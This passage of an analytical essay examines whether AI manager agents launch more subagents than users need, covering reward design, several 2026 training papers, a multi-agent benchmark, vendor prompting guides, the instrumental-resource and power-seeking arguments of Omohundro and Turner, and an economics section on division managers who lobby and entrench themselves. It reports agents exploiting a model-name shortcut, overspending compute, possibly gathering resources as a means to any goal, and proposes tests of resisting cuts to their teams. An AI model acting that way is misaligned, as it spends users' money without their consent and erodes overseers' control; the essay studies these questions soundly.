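The user does best with two subagents. The second adds 0.10 to the chance of success, which is more than its cost of 0.05, while the third adds only 0.04. A manager agent rewarded only for success chooses four, because the fourth still adds 0.01 and the agent's reward does not include the cost. It makes the same choice with or without the bonus. Four subagents leave the user with 0.55 after costs, the same as one subagent would.

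If the reward already penalizes using subagents, phasing out the bonus does matter. The manager agent chooses three subagents with the bonus and two without it. So a temporary bonus can get the manager to try delegating without permanently raising the number of subagents, provided that the penalty stays in place.

Real training is noisier than the table implies, because a learner sees only successes and failures and needs many of them to detect a small difference. Detecting the gain from a second subagent at the usual level of statistical confidence takes about 180 runs with one subagent and 180 with two. Detecting the gain from a third takes about 1,000 runs at each team size, and from a fourth about 15,000. A manager agent that starts out working alone would therefore move quickly to two subagents and might never reach four. But if a bonus has already brought the manager to four, the success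 reward does not push it back down. So the bonus can still affect spending after it is removed, even if the agent has acquired no preference for size.

### Copying an expert and editing the prompt

*AOrchestra* states its aim as task success minus a weighted cost, like the right reward in the example. But neither of its two methods for improving the manager agent trains on that formula.

The first method is imitation, in which the manager agent learns to reproduce an expert's decisions on recorded tasks. This raised its score on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for AI assistants, by 11.51 percent. The manager also learns the expert's spending habits. If the expert used four subagents where two would have been best, a manager that imitates it well will also use four, and it won't learn from its training what they cost.

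The second method rewrites the manager agent's prompt and leaves the model unchanged. After each round of tasks, another model reads the records, including the results and the costs, and proposes edits to the prompt. This raised the GAIA score by 3.03 percent and cut the average cost by 18.5 percent, so at least some of the earlier spending was waste. The result need not conflict with Su's experiments, in which incentive wording in a prompt had no detectable effect on success, because *AOrchestra*'s edits could also give the manager information about returns, such as specific advice about which model to use for which job.

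### Charging only for correct answers

*Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a manager agent with a reward that includes cost. The agent either answers a question itself or splits it into subtasks and picks one of nine commercial models for each. The most expensive model costs more than a hundred times as much per token as the cheapest, so the choice of model can affect spending more than the number of subtasks does.

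A correct answer earns 1 minus αĉ, where ĉ is the cost of the run on a scale from 0 to 1 and α is the weight on cost. Cui and colleagues set α at 0.1, so the most expensive correct answer still earns 0.9. A wrong answer earns at most 0.1, for a plan in the right format, regardless of cost.

This last rule prevents the manager agent from earning rewards for wrong answers that use few resources. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a hard question has a 5 percent chance of success with full resources and no chance with few. If every full-resource attempt carried a penalty of 0.1, the agent would expect to lose 0.05 by trying and would learn to give up. When the penalty applies only to correct answers, the agent expects to gain 0.045 and keeps trying.

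The rule also makes compute cheapest where success is least likely. An agent that expects to fail nine times out of ten pays, on average, a tenth of the full charge, while the user pays the full bill either way. This may be sensible during training, when the agent needs to explore hard problems. In deployment it could leave the agent with a habit of spending heavily on hopeless tasks. (A simplified formula in the paper's appendix subtracts the cost whether or not the answer is correct, so the exact rule is a little uncertain.)

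A reward that includes a penalty for cost may still set the penalty too low. In the example, if one subagent is at the bottom of the cost scale and four are at the top, Cui and colleagues' rule gives rewards of about 0.600, 0.671, 0.686 and 0.675 for one, two, three and four subagents. This calculation uses their method of scaling cost by its square root but leaves out the small reward for a well-formatted wrong answer. The manager agent would choose three subagents, which is better than four but still one too many. The weight on cost would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.16 before it chose two.

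Over the course of training, the system became both more accurate and cheaper:

| Stage of training | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.1% | $0.179 |
| After imitation | 61.3% | $0.169 |
| Reinforcement learning on whole runs | 74.5% | $0.161 |
| Runs that branch at selected decisions | 76.0% | $0.171 |
| Credit for individual turns | 77.0% | $0.101 |

Better choices can save money even without a penalty on spending, and Cui and colleagues did not report results for different values of α, so the table does not show how much of the saving came from the penalty. The largest drop in spending came in the last stage, when they began to assign credit separately to each of the manager agent's turns. The appendix describes a score for each turn that includes a penalty for unnecessary delegation. A penalty may work better when the agent can connect it to a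 particular decision.

The most striking overspending came from a side experiment. During training, Cui and colleagues normally showed the manager agent the nine models only under anonymous labels, which they reshuffled for every run. When they dropped this precaution for the version trained on whole runs, the cost per question rose from $0.16 to $0.82. Accuracy improved by less than one percentage point in each domain, so each additional correct answer cost more than $65.

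Cui and colleagues describe the model names as a shortcut that the agent exploits. A language model's training data contains many claims about which models are best, so the agent may have chosen famous ones without testing whether a cheaper one would do. That looks more like an overestimate of what the famous models would add than a preference for controlling more resources. It happened even though the reward included cost, perhaps because a penalty of at most 0.1 was too weak to correct it.

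### What happened when researchers removed the price

The clearest evidence that leaving cost out of the reward causes overspending comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to see what it contributed. In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a manager agent with separate rewards for success, low cost and well-formed plans. The manager sets an intermediate goal, plans the subtasks, assigns them to a cheap or an expensive subagent and then decides whether to continue.

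Liu and colleagues judge a manager agent's decision by returning to the point where the agent made it, having the agent choose again several times, and running the task forward from each choice. The cost reward compares the spending that follows each choice with the group's average, and is positive when the spending is below that average. Cost is the subagents' output tokens weighted by price, spending that Moonshot's critical steps leave out.

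They then trained another version without the cost reward:

| Tasks | Score with cost reward | Score without | Tokens with cost reward | Tokens without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 52.3 | 50.6 | 6,200 | 11,300 | 82% |
| Household and shopping simulations | 66.5 | 65.1 | 3,300 | 5,700 | 73% |
| Research questions | 14.2 | 13.5 | 10,400 | 12,900 | 24% |

The manager agent trained without the cost reward used far more compute and did slightly worse. In the one-to-four example, unpenalized compute slightly improves success, but here it didn't. Longer runs may give subagents more chances to make mistakes, or the cost reward may have helped the manager learn which steps mattered. Removing the cost reward hurt performance less than any other change Liu and colleagues tested, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have had little reason for concern.

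The effect of the cost reward also depended on how it was assigned to the agent's decisions. When Liu and colleagues kept the reward but replaced the branching runs with independent ones, token use rose by 13 to 33 percent and scores fell by about four points. Independent runs share no history, so there was no alternative decision from the same point to compare each decision with, and it was harder to tell which ones had increased token use. This is consistent with the drop in Uno-Orchestra's costs when its manager agent began to receive credit turn by turn.

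With the price in place, the manager agent became thriftier, though it did not always pick the cheapest subagent. Over training, the cheap subagent's share of calls rose from 59 to 75 percent on mathematics problems and from 62 to 77 percent on GAIA. On the household tasks it fell from 55 to 32 percent, as the manager shifted work to the stronger and more expensive subagent. By the end of training, runs took about 27 steps, against 36 for a version trained with a standard method. Zhang had found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trained a manager agent to decide when to stop. Liu and colleagues do not train that decision directly either, but charging for everything that follows a decision gives the agent a reason to finish sooner.

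These results come from a manager agent with only seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A stronger model might waste less even without a penalty for using subagents, because it would better predict when an extra subagent would be useless. But training would still give it no incentive to drop the fourth subagent in the example, which helps a little.

### A price that moves with spending

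Cui et al. and Liu et al. both score a manager agent's cost relative to other runs, rather than charging it what the user pays. In *E3-ORCH*, the formula divides the saving by the usual spread of costs within the group, so when there are two alternatives, the agent earns the same cost reward for using 100 tokens instead of 102 as for using 100 instead of 200.

*Uno-Orchestra* scales the cost of each run relative to the last 1,000 runs. If every run became twice as expensive, the scale would adjust, and the penalty for a typical run would stay the same. The manager agent always has some incentive to save, because a run that is cheaper than recent ones still gets a higher reward. But the reward doesn't fix how much extra success justifies a given expense. If a user wants the manager agent to stop where marginal return equals marginal cost, the penalty must be in the same units as the value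 of a correct answer.

### Habits that could outlast the reward

None of these experiments tests whether training can leave a manager agent with a lasting preference for size. Liu and colleagues trained separate versions with and without a penalty for using compute, so their experiment shows what an agent learns without the penalty, but not whether it would unlearn that behavior if the penalty were added later. The published tests of Kimi K2.5's swarm mainly compare the finished system with a single agent, and none compares it with a manager agent trained without the bonus for launching subagents.

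An experimenter could test for a lasting preference by training a manager agent with the bonus until it used four subagents, then removing the bonus and continuing the training with the full 0.05 deducted for each subagent. An agent that only followed its reward would drop to two subagents. An agent that settled at three, and stayed there after enough runs to detect the difference, would be acting as though it still received the bonus.

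Moonshot has seen a similar habit persist, but toward using too little compute. Models it trained under rigid token budgets often failed to use extra compute when they later had it, and cut their reasoning short on problems that needed more. Moonshot designed Toggle to avoid this. If that habit can outlast the limit that produced it, a habit of launching too many subagents might also persist after a bonus ends.

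## How many subagents current manager agents launch and what that buys

Anthropic and OpenAI publish guides that explain how each new model behaves, including how readily it launches subagents, and how programmers should adjust their prompts. The guides describe tendencies but give almost no counts. The numbers that companies publish are mostly limits and defaults. For example, OpenAI's programming interface lets three subagents work at once unless the programmer changes the setting, and OpenAI recommends three for most workloads. That default does not show how many subagents a typical run launches.

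### How developers describe their own models

Anthropic warns in *Prompting best practices* that Claude Opus 4.6 has "a strong tendency to use subagents" and might launch them where a simpler approach would do. For example, an agent can find where a program uses a certain function by running grep, a standard command that searches files for text. Opus 4.6 might launch subagents to explore the code instead, even when grep is faster and sufficient. Anthropic sells the tokens these subagents use, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

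Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* gives a milder warning about a later model, which delegates more readily than its predecessors. Anthropic considers this worthwhile for large, independent pieces of work, but on small tasks it multiplies cost and time. Anthropic suggests instructing the model to do the work itself if a handful of tool calls will finish it, and to launch one subagent instead of several if one is enough.

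Delegating more readily isn't always a fault. Claude Fable 5 also launches subagents more readily than earlier models, but in *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic rates it as much more dependable at directing them and tells developers to use them frequently. Anthropic recommends separate subagents to check Fable 5's work, because they tend to do better than a model criticising its own work. It advises against them for Opus 5, because that model already checks its own work well. Whether separate checkers are useful can therefore depend on the manager agent.

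| Model | Its developer's description |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Strong tendency to use subagents, sometimes where a direct search would do |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Tends to launch fewer by default |
| Claude Opus 5 | Delegates more readily than earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5 | Launches parallel subagents more readily than earlier models |
| GPT-6 Astra | May delegate less often than the programmer wants |

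The table does not show delegation rising steadily with every generation, which would be drift across successive models. Opus 4.8 interrupts the sequence, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* suggests a reason. The model tends to reason through a problem where others would call a tool, and launching a subagent is one kind of tool call.

Opus 5 changed in the other direction, and in several ways at once. According to Anthropic, it writes longer replies and documents, checks its work without being asked, and sometimes adds steps that nobody requested. Its readiness to delegate may be part of a general tendency to do more. Similarly, if an executive overspends on offices, travel and staff alike, a loose budget is probably enough to explain the hiring, without any special fondness for staff.

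The newest guides don't show whether recent models delegate more or less than earlier ones. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* has no warning about launching too many subagents, and its advice on delegation concerns a manager agent that sits idle while its subagents work. For Fable 5.2, the most recent model, Anthropic lists subagent delegation among the differences from earlier models but doesn't state how it changed.

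In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra may instead delegate too little for some workflows, and supplies a prompt to make it delegate more. OpenAI also discloses that it trained the model to divide work among parallel subagents. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly disclosed such training when Zhang surveyed the field in May. OpenAI does not describe the reward it used, but GPT-6 Astra is still evidence that training a model to delegate doesn't necessarily make it delegate too much.

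### What the instructions add

A product's rules affect how often its model delegates, so users can't observe the model's own inclinations directly. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that Claude Code often launches subagents on its own. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex launched them only when the user explicitly asked, so its users would have seen no unrequested delegation even if the model was inclined to delegate. With Opus 5, Claude Code's standard prompt includes an added instruction about delegation, so its users may see less delegation than a programmer who writes a prompt from scratch.

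A single sentence can greatly change how readily a model launches subagents. OpenAI offers programmers two sample messages for the same models. One forbids subagents unless the user asks for them, and the other tells the model to use them whenever parallel work "would materially improve speed or quality."

OpenAI's suggested prompt for GPT-6 Astra goes further, telling managers and subagents alike to delegate whenever doing so "could save time or improve quality." This instruction doesn't mention cost, so an agent that follows it faithfully should launch any subagent with some chance of helping. The manager agent rewarded only for success did this when it added a fourth subagent for a gain of 0.01.

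The instruction also applies to the subagents, so their number can grow quickly. If every agent launches four others and the process stops at the third level, the run contains 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 subagents. A limit of three working at once would make the others wait but would not reduce the total. OpenAI sets no fixed limit on the total or on the number of levels. In its Codex guide, OpenAI warns that allowing more levels can turn a broad instruction to delegate into repeated rounds of launching subagents.

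Stories about runaway spending are hard to use as evidence about an agent's preferences, because an obedient agent with a badly worded prompt might also launch hundreds of subagents. To rule that out, an investigator would need the prompt, the settings and the log, preferably from the user who paid the bill or the company that ran the model.

### Ten manager agents on eight tasks

*SwarmBench* compares different manager agents under the same conditions, which the guides do not. Gao and colleagues tested ten models on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. Three kinds mainly require splitting up the work: solving hard mathematics problems, answering questions that draw on two dozen or more documents, and downloading the right files from simulated websites full of drafts and near-duplicates. Three depend more on choosing the right subagents: reviewing scientific papers from several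 angles, looking for the cause of a software failure, and sending scouts and carriers across a hidden map to bring back treasure. In the last two, writing long survey articles and filling in tables from web searches, the hard part is combining what the subagents send back.

Every manager agent chose its subagents from the same six models. It could not use tools or answer a task itself, and it saw only part of the material. Gao and colleagues imposed these rules so that the scores would reflect management rather than the manager's own knowledge. Because managers could not search for themselves, the benchmark cannot detect needless delegation of the kind Anthropic describes, in which the manager would have done better with a quick search of its own.

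The managers' scores varied widely. GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5 out of 100 and came first on six of the eight tasks, while a small Qwen model averaged 25.2. Some tasks were too hard for almost all of them. In the treasure hunt, the best manager delivered about a tenth of the available value, and two delivered none.

Managers that spent more money generally scored higher on mathematics and file downloads. Spending more did not reliably improve accuracy on questions across documents, paper reviews, failure diagnosis, long articles or web searches, and some cheap runs on these tasks came close to the best score. The small Qwen model often cost more than a much larger model from the same family and did worse. Gao and colleagues attribute this to weaker managers needing more rounds of interaction and repeating work.

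### Busy subagents and saved time

The benchmark has two measures of parallel work. The parallelism rate is the time-weighted average number of subagents running at once, excluding periods when none are running. The parallelism gain is the total time taken by all model and tool calls, divided by the elapsed time of the run. A gain of 3 means the run would have taken roughly three times as long if each call had waited for the one before.

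Running more subagents at once did not reliably produce a larger gain. Kimi K2.5 ran the most, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had at least as large a gain with slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gain with a moderate number. Gao and colleagues conclude that time savings depend on how the manager arranges the work, especially on whether it avoids needless waiting and repetition.

Kimi K2.5, whose developer had rewarded it for launching subagents during part of its training, also came ninth of the ten models in average accuracy. The ranking is weak evidence about the effect of that reward, because the models differ in so many other ways. The model with the second-highest profile for parallel work, a large Qwen model, came third, and Kimi K2.5 did comparatively well on failure diagnosis and the treasure hunt.

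Even the gain can make a wasteful manager look good. Take the job of 60 files again, at one minute per file plus one minute for the manager:

| Subagents | Files checked by each | Minutes of work | Minutes elapsed | Parallelism gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 61 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 18, with every file checked three times | 10 | 181 | 11 | 16.5 |

The second manager gets three times the gain for duplicated checks that save no time. The measure compares a run with a slower version of itself, including any duplicated work, rather than with the best that one agent could have done.

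Waiting is easier to fix than duplication. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 finished coding tasks faster on average when the manager agent could keep working while its subagents ran. Quality, token use and cost stayed about the same. The model still often waited, and the time savings came from the runs in which it did not.

The return on extra subagents is also limited by how well the manager can use their results. Gao and colleagues had a language model grade each manager on splitting tasks, delegating them and combining the results, and combining consistently scored lowest. The grades agreed fairly well with a human's, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8. If a manager already struggles to combine six reports, a seventh may add little even when the subagent that wrote it has done good work.

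### One agent with the same budget

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model that appears in the benchmark both as a manager and as an agent working alone, which allows a direct comparison:

| Task | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 as manager |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| File downloads | 40.1 | 34.3 |
| Questions across many documents | 16.1 | 40.4 |
| Paper reviews | 65.4 | 78.2 |
| Failure diagnosis | 3.2 | 2.0 |
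| Treasure hunt | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Long articles | 26.2 | 40.5 |
| Web searches | 7.0 | 19.1 |

Managing a team raised the score on six tasks and lowered it on two, though the drop in failure diagnosis is too small to mean much. But a team uses more compute, and a lone agent might have improved as much with the same compute.

Gao and colleagues tested this on four of the tasks. They took the average cost of the team's runs as a budget and let a single Haiku 4.5 agent reason, criticise its answer and revise it until the budget ran out. The extra spending helped the lone agent on most tasks, but the team still did better on all four except failure diagnosis. On long articles, the larger budget raised the lone agent's score from 26.2 to 31.3, while the team scored 40.5. So about a third of the team's advantage there came from spending more, and the rest from how it spent the money.

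That second part reflects more than the benefit of dividing the work. The team could draw on five models besides Haiku 4.5, and some may have been better at particular jobs. Repeated revision may also not be the best way for a lone agent to use its budget. The questions across documents favour a team because the documents in each example average more than 200,000 tokens, and subagents can read them in smaller batches.

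Another comparison separates the effect of running subagents simultaneously from the effect of having them. Gao and colleagues compared their own system, which runs subagents simultaneously, with *AOrchestra*, which runs them one after another, both with GPT-5.4 as the manager. The parallel system scored much higher on questions across documents (48.8 against 36.0) and somewhat higher on long articles (48.2 against 43.6). The two were within a point on failure diagnosis and web searches. The systems differ in other respects, and the comparison does not hold cost equal, but it suggests that running subagents simultaneously sometimes improves only speed.

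These results broadly fit the developers' advice. In August 2026, OpenAI told customers that splitting complex work across several agents makes it faster and more intelligent, provided the work can run in parallel. In its current guide, OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends on the one before, the task is small, or several agents would be changing the same thing. OpenAI adds that extra subagents can increase token use.

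None of these comparisons shows whether a team was the right size, because a manager with twelve subagents can beat a lone agent on the same budget even if five subagents would have done at least as well.

### Ordinary reasons to launch too many

Old prompts can explain some of the excess. Programmers used to write forceful prompts to get models to use their tools at all. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 respond more strongly to such prompts than earlier models did, so a line like "If in doubt, use [tool]" now makes them use the tool too often. A company that upgraded its model and kept its prompt could therefore see delegation jump.

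Opus 5 checks its work without being told to, so it checks too much when a prompt also tells it to verify with a subagent. Anthropic reports that deleting such instructions reduces wasted tokens with no loss in quality. In this case, the agent did unnecessary work because the principal asked for it.

Instructions cannot be the whole explanation, since Anthropic also describes Opus 4.6 following several lines of research without being prompted. That probably comes from training. The tendency is strong in Opus 4.6, weaker in Opus 4.8 and stronger again in Opus 5, which looks more like the result of changes developers made between models than like a drive that grows with ability. But this is a guess, because Anthropic has not published the rewards behind these differences.

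Compute that is free to the agent may allow the habit to form. The user pays for the subagents, and nothing public shows whether either company's training penalises the model for using them. Both companies do let programmers set how much effort the model should make, and Anthropic recommends lowering that setting if Opus 4.6 keeps exploring too much. The setting is more like an instruction to economise than a price, because it reduces work in general and doesn't give the agent a figure to weigh against the value of one more subagent.

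Manager agents may also misjudge what their subagents can do. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 lessons drawn from earlier runs, including profiles of how well each available model had performed on particular tasks. Its scores rose on all four tasks, including from 10.0 to 16.4 on failure diagnosis. Leaving out the profiles lowered scores more than leaving out either of the other two kinds of lesson, so the managers evidently hadn't known how good their subagents were. It is unclear whether better information would also lead them to launch fewer subagents, because these experiments measured only accuracy.

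### Resources as a means to any goal

A more troubling possibility is that an agent gathers resources because they help with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the best-known early case for this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Computing and physical action both need resources such as time, matter and energy, so an agent with more of them can usually do more towards its goal, whether that is playing chess or proving theorems. Omohundro expected sufficiently advanced systems to seek resources unless their designers counteracted the tendency.

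Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized a related idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose a manager agent can hand back its spare compute, which leads to result A, or keep it, which leaves a choice between results B and C. The agent cares only about which result it ends up with, and each of the three is equally likely to be the one it values most. Handing back the compute is best only if the agent prefers A, so keeping it is best two thirds of the time. If keeping it left ten results open, keeping it would be best ten elevenths of the time.

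The theorems extend this counting argument to a wide class of situations. Roughly, suppose one choice leaves open a copy of every option the other does, plus others. Then among the rearranged versions of any goal, at least as many favour the wider choice as favour the narrower one. The result applies to agents that act optimally for their goals.

Both arguments have limits when applied to manager agents. Developers don't pick goals at random. If the reward accounts for the user's bill, training favours finishing the task and returning the unused compute, however many other goals would favour keeping it. Trained models also aren't optimal for any simple goal. They carry habits from training, and we can't infer those habits from a theorem about optimal behaviour.

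The behavior Anthropic describes also differs from what the arguments predict. An agent that wanted compute as a means to other goals would try to get a large budget and avoid wasting it. It would run the quick text search and save its subagents for later, because launching unnecessary ones uses compute and leaves it with fewer options. Omohundro expected such systems to use resources efficiently as well as acquire them.

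In very long sessions, especially when the software shows a countdown of remaining tokens, Anthropic has occasionally seen Fable 5 cut its own work short or offer to hand it off. This too is slight evidence against empire building, since an agent trying to gather resources would be more likely to ask for more tokens. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because the model also sometimes suggests starting a new session, which would give it fresh space to work in.

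Most manager agents now have little use for a reserve because their subagents and budgets end with the task. Omohundro's argument would apply more strongly to an agent that kept what it didn't use or could influence how much it received next time.

The explanations differ in what should reduce the excess:

| Explanation | What should reduce the number of needless subagents |
|---|---|
| Old or vague instructions | Deleting or rewriting them |
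| Unpriced compute | Charging the agent for subagents during training |
| Misjudged returns | Showing the agent what earlier subagents achieved |
| Compute as a means to other goals | Making unspent compute useless after the task |
| A preference for size | None of these on its own |

### How far the four tests have been run

The first test is whether the last units of compute were worth using. Anthropic's findings on verification are the closest evidence for a current model, because they compare the same model with and without the extra work and show equal quality. However, customers had asked for that compute, and Anthropic gives no figures. No published curve seems to show how a leading commercial model's results change as the number of subagents grows.

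The second test is whether the agent keeps overspending when it bears the cost itself. Liu and colleagues came close to running this test when they trained their small manager agent with and without a cost reward. Nobody appears to have tried it on Opus 4.6 or another model known to delegate too much.

Whether manager agents resist cuts to their subagents has been checked only informally. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8's delegation as steerable, and OpenAI finds that GPT-6 Astra tends to respond well when a prompt explains how and when to delegate. This is mild evidence against a strong preference for large teams. But an agent that gets an instruction before the work starts has no subagents to lose yet, so a proper test would remove subagents partway through a run.

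No published experiment seems to have let a manager agent choose between a small team and a large one when both were guaranteed to produce the same result. Such a test would be among the easiest to run because it needs no access to the model's training.

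## How division managers lobby for capital and why weak divisions gain

An executive who wants to run a large company still has a reason to divide its capital well, but a division manager gains mainly from his own division. He would like more capital for it even if another division could use the money better, and headquarters relies on him for much of what it knows about it. Economists have shown how the resulting lobbying can waste effort without changing any decision, and how it can lead a chief executive to move capital from strong divisions to weak ones.

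### The cost of trying to persuade

In a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts defined influence costs as the losses that arise when people inside an organisation try to sway its decisions for their own benefit. These include the effort spent on persuasion, the bad decisions that follow when it works, and whatever the organisation gives up to keep the problem under control.

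Milgrom and Roberts ask why one giant firm doesn't carry out all production. In principle, a large firm could do everything that several small firms do by leaving its units alone and stepping in only where that helps. They doubt any firm could stick to this. A boss with the authority to make good interventions can also make bad ones, and some bad ones are very profitable for particular people in the firm. Those people will work to bring them about, and others will work to prevent them. Bosses may also interfere too much without prompting, because they see managing as their job.

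Lobbying can be wasteful even when it fools nobody. Suppose any division manager can make his forecasts look 10 percent better by spending a month on the presentation. Headquarters knows this and marks down every forecast to match, so capital goes where it should. But headquarters would also mark down an honest forecast, so a manager who gave one would lose capital he deserved. Every manager therefore spends a month on work that gains the company nothing.

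Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts (1992), in *Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes*, analysed this kind of loss in companies with several units. In their model, managers spend time and effort trying to convince headquarters not to shrink their divisions. They fail to change its decisions, so investment is not distorted and the only loss is the time and effort. The prospect of decline and layoffs makes the problem worse, while a company with a single line of business would have less of it or none. Meyer and colleagues see this as one reason companies tend to sell units that perform poorly.

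A manager may also try to stop headquarters from selling his division. Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006), in *Synergies and Internal Agency Conflicts*, modelled a manager who can entrench himself by making the division less attractive to buyers. For example, a division might be worth 8 to its present owners and 12 to a buyer, but only 9 to the buyer if the manager has entrenched himself. If the division is an independent company, its board will sell at either price, so entrenchment achieves nothing. If it merges with another company and the combination adds 2 to its value, the merged company values the division at 10 and would sell it for 12 but not for 9. The manager now has a reason to entrench himself, and the company keeps a division worth 10 that it could have sold for 12. If the combination added 5 instead, the company would keep the division anyway, so the manager would have no reason to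 entrench himself. Combining divisions can therefore create this problem or remove it, depending on how much value the combination adds.

Companies can reduce lobbying by giving decision makers less discretion, though they then lose some useful interventions. Michael Powell, in *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, argues that rigid practices that otherwise seem inefficient can be the best response. Milgrom and Roberts describe an extreme example from the diamond trade, where a rigid practice prevented wasteful haggling between buyer and seller. In 1980, De Beers's selling organisation supplied more than 80 percent of the world market. Every five weeks it offered each buyer a box of sorted stones at a fixed price. Buyers could inspect the stones for as long as they liked and point out sorting errors, but they could not negotiate, and De Beers stopped inviting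 those who refused a box. Haggling over each stone would have taken both sides a lot of expert effort, mostly to settle who got the better of the deal.

### Why weak managers lobby more

Meyer and colleagues' model explains why effort is wasted on lobbying, but not why capital is misallocated. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, explains how lobbying can also change which divisions get capital.

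The model has two periods. In the first, each division manager splits his time between running his division and improving his chances of a job elsewhere, for instance by going to industry conferences and accepting needless speaking engagements. In the second, the chief executive allocates new capital between the divisions and has to persuade both managers to stay, because replacing either would reduce output so much that she always prefers to keep them.

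Each manager's private benefit is a fraction γ of his division's output. A manager stays if

wage + γ × (his division's output) ≥ outside option

where the outside option is what he would get by leaving. Scharfstein and Stein call this the retention constraint. (A subagent that can't leave for another job would need some other source of leverage.) In a second version of the model, the manager makes himself hard to replace, for example by setting up accounts that no successor could understand. The results are broadly similar.

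The example of the two subagents also works for two divisions. With *c* units of capital, the weak division produces √*c* and the strong one 3√*c*. The best split of the company's 10 units gives 1 to the weak division, which produces 1, and 9 to the strong one, which produces 9. If γ is 0.1, the managers' private benefits are 0.10 and 0.90.

Suppose either manager can build an outside option worth 0.15 by neglecting his division in the first period, which cuts the division's output in that period by a fifth. If the divisions also produce 1 and 9 in the first period, neglect reduces the weak manager's private benefit by 0.02 and the strong manager's by 0.18.

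The weak manager gains from doing this. His outside option of 0.15 is better than the 0.10 he would get by staying, so the chief executive has to give him another 0.05, and he gave up only 0.02 to get it. The strong manager would give up 0.18 for an offer that nobody would expect him to accept, since he gets 0.90 where he is. In general, a manager gains from lobbying when his outside option is worth more than the sum of his private benefit under the best split and the private benefit he loses through neglect. Both amounts are smaller in a weak division.

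### Why the chief executive pays in capital

At this point the company has only a pay problem. A wage of 0.05 would keep the weak manager, and capital could stay where it produces most. But the chief executive decides how to pay him, and she has interests of her own. She wants to maximise

φ × (total output) − wages

where φ is the fraction of output that she receives as a private benefit. She can't keep the capital budget for herself, because investors can check that the company turned it into buildings and equipment. They can't check whether it went to the right division. The operating budget, which pays for wages and also for things like travel and administration, is harder to police. The model assumes that she can spend on herself whatever she saves on managers' wages, so each unit of wages costs her a full unit.

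Scharfstein and Stein admit this assumption is extreme and show that a milder one is enough. The chief executive only needs some reason to hold wages down. Her bonus might depend on profit, or she might plan to sell shares soon and want to report high earnings first.

In the example, φ is also a tenth. To satisfy the weak manager without paying him a wage, the chief executive has to raise the weak division's output from 1 to 1.5, which takes 2.25 units of capital. That leaves 7.75 for the strong division.

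| How she keeps the weak manager | Capital, weak / strong | Total output | Wage | Cost to her | Lost output plus wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | 1 / 9 | 10.00 | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| Capital only | 2.25 / 7.75 | 9.85 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

Moving capital costs the company three times as much as paying the wage. But the chief executive bears only a tenth of the lost output, so moving capital costs her less than a third as much as paying the wage would, and she moves the capital. The strong manager's private benefit falls from 0.90 to about 0.84. He has no better job to go to, so she doesn't have to compensate him.

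Moving the first bit of capital to the weak division costs almost nothing, because under the best split the last unit produces the same in both divisions. The cost grows as she moves more. She stops when the weak manager is willing to stay without a wage, when the strong manager would leave if she took any more from him, or when moving more capital would cost her more than paying the rest in cash. The third condition is met when the ratio of the strong division's marginal return to the weak one's reaches 1 + γ/φ.

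In the example that limit is 2, and she stops at a ratio of about 1.6. If the weak manager's outside option were worth 0.20, she would reach the limit, giving his division about 3.1 units and paying him a wage of about 0.025. Output would fall by about 0.35.

### Two conflicts of interest

Managers' lobbying and the chief executive's self-interest each do little damage to the allocation of capital on their own. Without lobbying, the chief executive would choose the best split, as in Stein's model of winner-picking.

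Suppose the managers lobby but the chief executive is loyal, meaning she cares as much about lost output as about wages. She would still move a little capital, because moving the first bit reduces output so little. The best choice for the company is to give the weak division 1.19 units and pay its manager a wage of 0.041. Output would fall by only 0.004, and the total cost would be slightly less than with cash alone. The large transfer happens only when a manager can demand extra pay and the chief executive would rather use someone else's money to provide it.

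In this model, investors would make things worse by cutting the operating budget to leave the chief executive less to spend on herself. If she has no cash for wages, she can keep the weak manager only by giving his division more capital.

The divisions also have to be unequal for lobbying to distort the allocation of capital. Suppose both are weak, each producing √*c*, and both managers have outside options worth 0.25. With 5 units each, each manager gets a private benefit of about 0.224, so the chief executive has to pay each a wage of about 0.026, or 0.053 in total. If she moves one unit from the first division to the second, the second manager needs only 0.005, but the first needs 0.050. Total wages rise to 0.055 and output falls. She therefore keeps the even split, which is efficient, and pays both managers in cash, though they still waste time on lobbying.

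Managers of middling divisions can lobby in self-defence. Each would be content with his share under the best allocation of capital, but not if the other manager's lobbying reduced it. If each expects the other to lobby, both may do so, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Splitting the company in two would stop this. Splitting a company with one strong and one weak division would stop the transfer of capital between them, but the weak division's manager would still look for outside offers, and his new boss would have to match them in cash.

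### What if managers simply like having capital?

The model makes the convenient assumption that a manager's private benefit is a fixed share of his division's output. Under the best split, another unit of capital then adds the same amount to either manager's private benefit, so when the chief executive has to top up both managers' pay, she can't save on wages by moving capital between them.

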